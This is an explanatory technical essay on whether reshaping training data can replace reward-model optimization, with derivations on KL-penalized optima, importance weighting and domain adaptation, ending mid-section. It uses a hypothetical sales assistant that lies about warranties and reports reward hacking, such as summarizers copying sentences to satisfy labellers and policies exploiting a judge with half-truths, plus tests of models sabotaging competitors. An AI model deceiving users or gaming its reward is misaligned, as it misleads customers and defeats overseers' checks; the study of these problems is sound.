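# Can reshaping the training data replace optimizing against a learned reward?

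## What are the two ways of changing a model's behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. It acquires its behaviour in training, and a developer can change that behaviour in two ways. The first is to change the training data by removing some of the text, giving some of it more weight, or writing new text. The second is to have the model answer prompts, score the answers with a second network, and adjust the model until its answers score well. This second network, called the reward model, is trained on human or AI judgments about which answers are better. The best-known version of the second method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

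Developers usually combine the two. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on machine-written documents, then on example conversations, then with rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says that training with rewards takes much more computing power and time than training on examples, and that its data costs much more. Training with rewards also has a characteristic failure, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. These drawbacks explain the interest in whether well-chosen data could be enough on its own.

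Suppose a developer wants a model that doesn't deceive its users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, says Claude should be helpful while avoiding deceptive actions. A retailer uses the model as a sales assistant and instructs it to close the sale. A customer asks whether a phone's warranty covers water damage, which it does not. The model can admit this or lie.

### Why a model imitates its data

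A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model generates new text by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. In training, an algorithm goes through existing text and adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable.

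Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show what this procedure aims at. Write $p$ for the source distribution, meaning the distribution of the data available for training, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Next-token training minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right]=\text{constant}-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

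The left-hand side is the KL divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions, which is zero only when they are identical. The constant does not depend on the model, so making the real text more probable moves the model towards the source distribution. A perfect learner would recover that distribution completely, and *Express Your Doubts* (2025) calls such a model an "ideal estimator". Real models don't fully recover it because their data and capacity are limited.

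If assistants in the training text lie in seven out of ten conversations like the sales assistant's, a well-trained model will lie in about seven out of ten as well, because the training objective doesn't score a lie as worse than the truth. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) therefore calls the likelihood of the data "largely orthogonal" to helpfulness, honesty and safety.

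Developers apply this same objective in several stages. The first, pretraining, is by far the largest. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

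Midtraining is the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, define it as training on more specialized text, such as code, mathematics or instructions, mixed with some general pretraining text. It is shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, add reasoning and the handling of long documents to its usual purposes. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024 and notes that no precise definition is widely agreed on. If the mixture contains no general text, the stage is called continued pretraining. Liu and colleagues compared the two on code and mathematics and found that midtraining produced better results on the specialized task and preserved more of what the model had learned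 in its general training.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a person or another model writes good answers to a set of prompts, and the model is trained further to predict each answer from its prompt. Baptista and colleagues note that the optimization problem is typically identical to the one in pretraining, but the dataset is different and much smaller. All three stages train the model to imitate, so a developer who works within them can steer it only by choosing what it imitates.

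### Filtering, reweighting and synthesis

Each example in a dataset can carry a weight. With prompts $x_i$, responses $y_i$ and weights $w_i\ge 0$, the training loss becomes

$$L_w(\theta)=-\sum_i w_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Ordinary training gives every training example a weight of 1. Filtering allows only weights of 0 and 1, so the developer deletes some examples and leaves the rest unchanged. If a classifier could find every lie in the warranty conversations and give it a weight of 0, an ideal learner would train only on honest replies and produce only honest replies.

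Reweighting can give each conversation any non-negative weight. This is useful if the classifier often mistakes honest replies for lies, because the developer can give suspect conversations less weight instead of discarding them. Suppose honest replies make up 30% of the source distribution and 90% of the target distribution, which is the one the developer wants the model to produce. Each honest reply should then get a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each lie a weight of 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14. This ratio of target to source probability is called the importance weight.

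Real curation is cruder than this arithmetic. According to Baptista and colleagues, developers of commercial models commonly remove harmful material, copyrighted content, duplicates and outliers from web text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of a filter used for alignment. Its main experiment, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, compares an ordinary model with one whose pretraining omitted every document rated 3 or higher on a safety scale.

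Developers mostly reweight data by source, giving all the code one weight, all the mathematics another, and so on. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, the share of replayed pretraining text falls from 13% to 9% over three midtraining stages. Developers often choose such proportions by training several times on different mixtures and comparing benchmark scores. The choice can have a large effect or almost none. When Liu and colleagues made code 20% of the midtraining data for a one-billion-parameter model, its prediction loss on Python after fine-tuning fell from 2.174 to 1.888. Mixing in general instructions instead left the loss at 2.174.

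The weights of 3 and 0.14 give the intended result for warranty questions because the data contain warranty questions. But a developer who deletes deceptive documents from a web corpus hopes the model will also be honest about other topics, such as insurance, and in roles that no document describes. Whether it will depends on how the network generalizes, which the data weights do not determine.

Synthesis adds text that was not in the source. For example, a third reply to the customer might admit that the warranty excludes water damage and mention that the assistant had instructions to claim otherwise. If no conversation in the source contains anything like this, somebody has to write it, because a count of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

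The new text may be demonstrations, such as conversations in which an assistant gives that third reply. It may also be documents about how the model behaves and why. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the usual way to produce such documents. The developer splits one written specification into separate facts or values, and a language model then generates many documents, each reinforcing a few of them. The documents vary in type, scenario and framing but must agree in content. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports using a similar method on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, followed by chat fine-tuning.

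Such documents can change what a model learns from the same data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different specification. Both specifications contained the same cheese preferences, but one justified them by affordability and the other by attachment to America. Both copies then went through SFT on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper things in art, transport and fashion, while the second leaned towards pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Similarly, the sales assistant's honest replies about warranties fit both "do not deceive customers" and "avoid complaints to the retailer". These rules lead to different behaviour when a lie would go unnoticed, and a document that explains the reason for honesty may determine which one the model learns.

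The operations can also overlap so much that one adds little to the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that filtering out existing discussion of AI brought only marginal gains when the training already included positive synthetic documents about AI.

### Training against a learned reward

The reward route drops imitation as the goal. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early version for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and later work still resembles it. They treated GPT-2 as a policy, a distribution over responses to each prompt. They sampled four responses to a prompt, asked a person to pick the best, and repeated this thousands of times.

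Later projects mostly ask for a choice between two responses. A reward model $r$ then gives each response a numerical score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a predicted choice:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the honest reply about the warranty scores 1.5 and the lie scores −0.5, the difference is 2, and the formula predicts that a judge prefers the honest reply 88% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. To fit the reward model, the developer usually takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and trains the resulting model to minimize $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected comparisons.

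The scores reflect the judges' preferences and mistakes. When researchers on Ziegler's team compared four texts for positive sentiment, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time; guessing would produce 25% agreement. A labeller who does not know the terms of a warranty may well prefer a confident but false answer about it.

The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to maximize

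$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a collection of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before reward training. The first term is the expected reward. The second, the KL penalty, grows as the policy moves away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in the responses and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, people judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

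The algorithm repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, called on-policy data, then scores them, subtracts the penalty and raises the probability of the responses that did better than others. Baptista and colleagues note that optimizing the reward therefore requires generating text during training, whereas pretraining and fine-tuning can work entirely from a fixed dataset. As the policy changes, it produces text that the reward model was not trained on. Ziegler and colleagues therefore tried collecting new comparisons during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, their labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one whose reward model had been trained only on the original model's output. Collecting new comparisons made no difference for matters of style.

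Optimizing against a learned reward changes the sales assistant differently. Nobody writes correct replies for it to copy, but it already tells the truth three times in ten. The truthful replies score higher than the lies, so training makes them more common until the penalty outweighs the gain. An exact formula connects the result to a reweighting of the reference policy.

This can take little human labour. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 comparisons for their style tasks, after which people preferred the new model's continuations to the old one's 86% of the time. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert, and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the human judges with a program that checks the answer, but no program checks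 whether a reply is deceptive.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparison pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. Lambert warns against treating DPO as a data method because it still fits a reward model, implicit in the policy's probabilities, even though it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

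### What "replace" could mean

The claim that data shaping can replace reward optimization covers three different claims, and the sections that follow test each of them.

Replacing reward training may mean reaching the same behaviour by shaping the data. The sales assistant would then tell the truth equally often, on warranties and elsewhere, whichever way its developer had trained it. Many people in the field believed something like this in 2023. Lambert recalls that the phrase "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was popular then (instruction tuning is SFT on instructions and answers), and he considers the evidence plainly against it. One reason he gives is that an SFT example shows only a response to copy, while reward training also teaches the model which responses to avoid.

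Replacing optimization against a learned reward may mean doing without any learned judge. This is a strict demand, because developers often use a learned judge to choose the training data. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios that tempt a model to do harm for the sake of its goal, for example by sabotaging a competitor's work. They used a language model as a judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted, and fine-tuned on those. Misbehaviour in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The result was worse when they selected transcripts by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. Although the policy in this experiment was never trained against a reward, it imitated transcripts selected with a learned judge, and the judge's poor assessment of the situation affected the data. Rejection sampling works similarly. The developer samples many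 responses, keeps the ones that a reward model scores highest, and applies SFT to them. To avoid using a learned judge at all, the developer of the sales assistant would have to sort its conversations by hand or by a fixed rule.

Finally, it may mean avoiding the failures that optimization pressure causes. A policy trained hard against an imperfect score tends to find the score's errors. The summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, possibly because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. A sales assistant under the same pressure might learn to give replies that the judge rates as candid but that leave out the exclusion for water damage. A filter built on that judge would pass the same half-truths, but it could only select from replies already written, whereas the reward-trained policy keeps trying new ones.

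## When is reweighting data the same as optimizing a reward?

Reward training and imitation can have exactly the same target policy. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derived the data weights that make the targets match in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. They studied rewards from programs that check answers, but the algebra holds for any bounded reward, including a learned one.

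### The policy that reward training aims at

Take a single prompt, so that the policy $\pi$ is just a distribution over responses $y$. The KL-penalized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm:

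$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

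The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. The target of reward training is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. As $\beta$ decreases, $\pi^*$ moves away from the reference policy and concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

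In the warranty example, the sales assistant starts out honest 30% of the time, and the reward model scores honesty 2 points above lying. With $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of an honest reply by $e^2\approx 7.4$, which gives 76% honest replies. With $\beta=0.5$, the factor is $e^4\approx 55$ and the share is 96%. The starting policy, $\beta$ and the gap between the scores determine this share, so the developer never chooses it directly.

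### Reaching the same policy by imitation

Suppose now that the developer samples responses from some distribution $q$, gives each a weight $w$, and applies SFT. Shu and colleagues show that this fits the distribution proportional to $q(y)\,w(y)$. The sampler determines which responses can appear, and the weights determine how much each one counts. If the samples come from the reference policy, the weights that produce $\pi^*$ are therefore

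$$w(y)=\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

These are importance weights, with $\pi^*$ as the target and the reference policy as the source. They are the only weights on reference samples that make $\pi^*$ the optimum, apart from a constant factor for each prompt. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, derived the same weighted loss for RLHF, with $r$ taken from a learned reward model.

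Suppose a customer asks a question on which the assistant lies more often, such as how long the phone will receive security updates. The reference policy lies with probability 0.90, gives the correct date with probability 0.09, and with probability 0.01 gives the date and also mentions a competing phone with longer support. The reward model scores these replies 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The exponential factors are then $e^0=1$, $e^2\approx7.39$ and $e^4\approx54.6$, and

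$$Z=0.90\times1+0.09\times7.39+0.01\times54.6\approx2.11.$$

Dividing the factors by $Z$ gives weights of about 0.47, 3.50 and 25.9, and the target probabilities are 0.426, 0.315 and 0.259. Out of 1,000 sampled replies, about 900 are lies, and together they count as much as 426 unweighted examples. The ten or so replies that mention the competitor count as much as 259. The estimate is noisy because these few replies have such large weights, and the effective sample size measures that noise.

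The developer does not know $Z$, so they estimate it for each prompt by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over the sampled responses. An error in this estimate multiplies all the weights for that prompt by the same factor, which changes how much the prompt counts in training but not its target. Shu and colleagues suggest that this is why easy prompts with many high-scoring responses often dominate the updates.

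The simple formula fails if the samples come from a distribution $q$ other than the reference policy. The weights then need an extra factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/q$. Without it, the training target is proportional to $q\,e^{r/\beta}$. According to Shu and colleagues, this problem affects the method of Du and colleagues, who derive their loss for samples from the reference policy but train on batches from a fixed dataset. A developer who trusts the dataset more than the model may prefer the result, but it is no longer the optimum of the original reward objective.

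### What a filter optimizes

A filter gives every response a weight of 1 or 0, so it acts as a reward with two values. Matching the filter exactly requires a reward of minus infinity for rejected responses, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward. A reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones approaches the filter as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

At ordinary values of $\beta$, the penalized optimum keeps some of the responses that a filter would remove. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with two equally likely responses that have rewards of 1 and 0. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum gives the better response a probability of 88%, while a filter gives it 100%. For the three replies about security updates, different ways of weighting the same samples lead to these policies:

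| Weights on the reference samples | Resulting probabilities | Expected reward | KL from reference | Penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (no change) | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| The reward itself | 0, 0.82, 0.18 | 1.18 | 2.33 | 0.02 |
| 1 if the reward is at least 1, else 0 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 1.10 | 2.30 | −0.05 |
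| 1 for the best reply only | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 4.61 | −0.30 |

Both filters raise the expected reward more than the exponential weights do, but they score worse on the penalized objective than no training at all. Filtering can still suit a developer who never wants a lie, because for that developer the chosen $\beta$ is too large. But a filter and a penalized reward can have different targets even when the same judge supplies the scores. Each policy falls short of the optimal penalized objective by $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. More data or computing power can't remove this shortfall, because better training only fits the wrong target more closely. Shu and colleagues find such a mismatch in STaR, which trains on samples with correct answers, and in ReST, which trains on samples that score above a threshold.

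For any positive weights $w$, the reweighted distribution is also the optimum of a reward, $\beta\log w$. In the earlier example, weights of 3 for honest replies and about 0.14 for lies raised the honest share from 30% to 90%. With $\beta=0.5$, a reward model that scores honest replies 1.52 points above lies has the same optimum.

Filtering and reward training also update the parameters in the same direction when the reward is 1 or 0. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for reward training, raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward, so rejected responses, which get a reward of 0, have no effect. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that the REINFORCE update then equals an SFT update on the accepted responses, multiplied by the share accepted. If 300 of 1,000 responses pass, the REINFORCE step is 0.3 times as long as the SFT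 step.

With several prompts, the SFT and REINFORCE updates can differ in direction. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to how each method averages. REINFORCE averages over all responses, so the successes from a prompt with a 90% success rate get nine times the total weight of those from a prompt with a 10% success rate. If SFT averages the successes within each prompt and then weights the prompts equally, the harder prompt has more influence than it does under REINFORCE.

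The match also holds only while the samples come from the current policy. Further SFT on the same 300 replies moves the model toward their distribution but no further, whereas REINFORCE draws new samples after each update and keeps optimizing the reward.

### Reward-weighted regression and the lower bound

The idea of turning rewards into data weights predates today's language models. In reward-weighted regression, a learner collects attempts at a task, weights each by its reward or an increasing function of it, and fits a policy to the weighted attempts with supervised learning. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, cite Peters and Schaal (2007) for the method. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, took up the general idea because supervised learning had been extremely successful, while reinforcement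 learning remained hard to apply to new problems.

If each example is weighted by its reward, training fits the model to the source distribution multiplied by the reward. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, note that ordinary SFT is the special case where every retained example has a reward of 1.

But why should imitating successes raise the expected reward of a policy that may already have moved away from the data? Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a lower bound. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 otherwise, let $p$ be the source distribution, and let $c$ be the share of source responses that pass. The model's success rate is

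$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}R(y)\right].$$

The second equality assumes that the model produces only responses that the source could also produce. For any positive number $u$, $u\ge1+\log u$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{p(y)}\right)\right]=c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^+}[\log\pi_\theta(y)]+\text{constant},$$

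where $p^+$ is the distribution of the filtered data. The right-hand side is the SFT objective on that data, up to constants. SFT therefore raises a floor under the success rate.

The inequality is an equality only at $u=1$, where the model and the source give a response the same probability. If the assistant starts by perfectly imitating data in which 30% of replies are honest, the floor and the success rate are both 0.30. Suppose training then raises the probability of every honest reply by the same factor. When the assistant is honest 60% of the time, the floor is $0.3(1+\log2)\approx0.51$, and when it is honest 100% of the time, the floor is only 0.66.

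Uneven changes widen the gap much more. Consider a policy that is always honest but never uses one particular phrasing from the filtered data. Its success rate is 1, but the floor is minus infinity because it includes the logarithm of that phrasing's probability, which is zero. SFT would push the policy back towards the missing phrasing, although using it would not increase the reward.

Zhu and colleagues describe a general method that tightens the bound by multiplying each example's term by $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q$ is an auxiliary distribution the developer chooses. The bound is tight when $q$ equals the current policy. Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted SFT optimizes a tighter bound of this kind and reportedly scores 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. If $q$ is always the current policy, the weights become $\pi_\theta/p$ and the update is the same as the one Le Roux and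 colleagues give for REINFORCE on stored samples, so fully tightening the bound turns SFT into reward optimization.

The ratio $\pi_\theta/p$ for a whole response is a product of one ratio per token, so it can vary enormously between responses. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this product to weight examples during SFT, before reward training. The weights contain no reward, so the average update would be zero if the stored responses were an unselected sample covering everything the model can produce and the weights stayed fixed during each update. Any new behaviour must therefore come from how the responses were selected.

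Another group of methods starts from the SFT gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites it as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and a weight of $1/\pi_\theta$, so a demonstration to which the model gives a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 1,000. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation in *GFT* and attribute exploding gradients to this weight. That goes too far for ordinary SFT, because the weight only makes up for the fact that the model would sample the demonstration once in 1,000 attempts, whereas the dataset supplies it every time. The derivation does show that SFT gives unlikely demonstrations as much weight as likely ones.

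Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), the method in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiplies the loss by the model's own probability, which cancels the weight. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives a tighter bound than SFT whenever the model assigns some demonstrations a higher probability than others. However, it creates a feedback loop in which training concentrates on the demonstrations that already have a high probability under the model. After training on 10,000 medical questions with DFT, Llama 2 7B scored 29.2%, down from 31.4% before training. Adding a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point raised the score to 42.0%, compared with 33.4% for plain SFT.

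*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits the model's movement differently, by no longer raising a token's probability once it is 28% higher than under a recent copy of the model. Ordinary SFT on mathematics reduced the instruction-following score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 73.9 to 54.4, while the proximal method left it at 73.0. Importance weights and penalties borrowed from reward training can therefore improve SFT without a new reward.

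### When a separate reward model adds nothing

So far the reward was given, but in RLHF the developer has to learn it from comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compares two procedures to find out what learning a reward can contribute. The offline procedure fits a policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does. The online procedure fits a reward model to the same comparisons and then optimizes the policy against it, as in RLHF.

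A policy can itself serve as a scoring function, with a response's log-probability as its score. The offline procedure puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and looks for the policy whose predictions best match the judges' choices. The first theorem states that the online procedure ends with the same policy under these assumptions:

- The reward network can express exactly the scoring functions that the log-probabilities of the available policies can express.
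- Both procedures find the exact optimum of their objectives.
- The online procedure has no reference policy. It adds a bonus for the policy's entropy (its randomness) instead of the KL penalty.

Both procedures search the same set of scoring functions for the best fit to the same comparisons, so they find the same function. Every function in the set is the log-probability of some available policy, so we can write the one they find as $\log\hat\pi$. With the entropy bonus at its standard weight, the optimal policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r}$, and $e^{\log\hat\pi}=\hat\pi$. Reward training therefore returns $\hat\pi$, the policy the offline procedure already found.

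A second theorem adds the reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same solution. It also assumes that the available policies include the best-fitting ones among all conceivable policies, both with and without the reference term. The proofs assume for simplicity that each optimum is unique. The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference states both theorems for sets of optima instead.

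The third theorem concerns SPIN, a method that treats each human demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. The expected update of SPIN's linear form is identical to the SFT update, because the model's samples contribute a term that averages to zero. This result holds without any assumption about which policies or rewards are available.

Preference data is still necessary. In the first two theorems, the "likelihood" in the title of Swamy and colleagues' paper is the likelihood of the judges' choices, so somebody must still compare good responses with bad ones. The theorems show that, under ideal conditions, a separate reward model and sampling during training bring no benefit. Swamy and colleagues also argue informally that new samples add no information about what people prefer, because their scores come from a reward model trained on the old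 comparisons. That argument does not apply when people judge the new samples, as they did in some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

The most demanding assumption is that rewards and policies match. Developers often build both from the same network, but equal capacity does not make the two equally easy to learn from limited data. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the online procedure did better than the offline one even though both used the same starting model and comparisons.

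### When the model cannot fit the target

The equivalence between weighted imitation and reward training also assumes that the model can represent the target $\pi^*$. If it cannot, the two methods produce different approximations. Weighted imitation minimizes the forward KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$, which averages over the target's responses, so the penalty is large when the model gives little probability to something the target often produces. Reward training minimizes the reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$, which averages over the model's responses, so the penalty is large when the model often produces something the target almost never does.

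Suppose the ideal policy answers the warranty question with a plain "no" 49.5% of the time and offers separate water-damage insurance another 49.5%. The remaining 1% of the time, it gives a muddled reply that combines the two and leaves the customer thinking the phone is covered. Suppose a weak model can learn only one of two policies. One gives the three kinds of reply equal probability. The other says a plain "no" 98% of the time and gives each of the other replies 1% of the time.

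| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Mostly a plain "no" | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Weighted imitation selects the even spread, so a third of the replies mislead the customer. Reward training selects the plain "no" and loses nearly all the insurance offers. The reverse divergence does better here if the developer cares most about avoiding deception, but the forward divergence may do better when variety matters, as in creative writing.

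For the same reason, a low imitation loss does not guarantee a nearly optimal reward objective. Shu and colleagues prove such a guarantee only for the case where the model's probabilities are already close to the target's, and their counterexample, which uses a rare response, shows that it does not hold in general.

Negative weights on bad responses don't solve this problem by themselves, because the loss keeps falling as a bad response's probability approaches zero and has no minimum. Le Roux and colleagues found that this eventually ruins the model when the training samples come from an older policy. They multiply the push against a bad response by the ratio of its current to its original probability, capped at 1, so that the push fades as the response becomes rare. Dropping the bad responses also keeps training stable, but the model then stays closer to the distribution that produced the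 data and may have few good responses to imitate on hard problems.

### Where the weights come from

When the developer's own model wrote a response, the source probability in its importance weight is easy to compute. The target probability, which is how often an ideal assistant would give that response, is unknown. Without samples from the target, the developer needs another way to judge which responses should become more common. The weight formula $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ expresses that judgment as a reward $r$. Conversely, a developer who assigns any positive weights $w$ also assigns the reward $\beta\log w$.

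Weighted imitation therefore often needs a learned reward model too, but uses it to prepare the data rather than in the training loop. Errors in the reward model can still harm the result. Du and colleagues wanted to train on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, but the reward models that went with it often scored the rejected response above the chosen one. This seriously damaged their method, so they switched to another dataset.

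Human-written demonstrations are the clearest exception. If the retailer's staff write honest replies to customers' questions, those replies are samples from the target, and SFT can give each a weight of 1. The replies already reflect the writers' judgment, so no network has to learn it, but the target also includes the writers' mistakes. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extracts a reward function from demonstrations, so such data do imply a reward, though ordinary SFT never has to estimate it.

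Reweighting can easily introduce a learned reward, even when no one has compared any responses. For example, a developer with a few hundred demonstrations and a large unsorted corpus might train a classifier to distinguish the two, then give more weight to the documents that most resemble the demonstrations. The classifier then acts as a learned reward, and the model will imitate any documents the classifier misidentifies as demonstrations. Fixed rules and answer-checking programs would avoid a learned reward, but they cannot detect deception in general.

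A judge can also have a smaller role, setting only how much the model learns from each expert solution. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) samples two answers from the model for each mathematics problem, checks them with a program, and weights the expert's solution by the share that were wrong. If both answers are right, the problem has no influence on that update. The weight depends only on the problem, so it doesn't affect which solution the model imitates. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 57.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark when trained this way, compared with 52.2% with ordinary SFT. A mistake by the checker could waste training effort but not put a wrong solution into the data.

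## When can the target behaviour be learned from the available data?

Reweighting can make good responses more common only if the data contain some and the developer can recognize them. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, studies how well a learner can do when these conditions are only partly met. The learner trains on a source distribution but is judged by its errors on a target distribution. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from current users' email and then has to work for a new user, who gets different email and may disagree about what is spam. Similarly, customers may ask the sales assistant about things that rarely came up in the recorded conversations, and the retailer wants different answers from the recorded ones.

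### Source error, divergence and joint error

Most of the theory is about classifiers, which give each input one of two labels, such as spam and not spam. Let $H$ be the set of rules that the learner can choose from. Write $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$ for the share of source examples that a rule $h$ gets wrong, and $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ for the same share on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved that every rule in $H$ satisfies

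$$\mathrm{err}_T(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

Labelled source data are enough to measure the source error, $\mathrm{err}_S(h)$.

The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares the inputs and ignores their labels. Any two rules disagree on some share of the source inputs and on some share of the target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between these shares for any pair of rules:

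$$\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h\ne h']-\Pr_T[h\ne h']\Big|.$$

Half the divergence ranges from 0 to 1. A developer can estimate it without any labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier gets 5% of each sample wrong, the estimate is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is 0. Strictly, the classifier must be one that marks the inputs on which two rules in $H$ disagree. Finding the best one is usually infeasible, so in practice developers approximate it with an ordinary trained classifier.

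The last term is the joint error,

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_T(h)\big].$$

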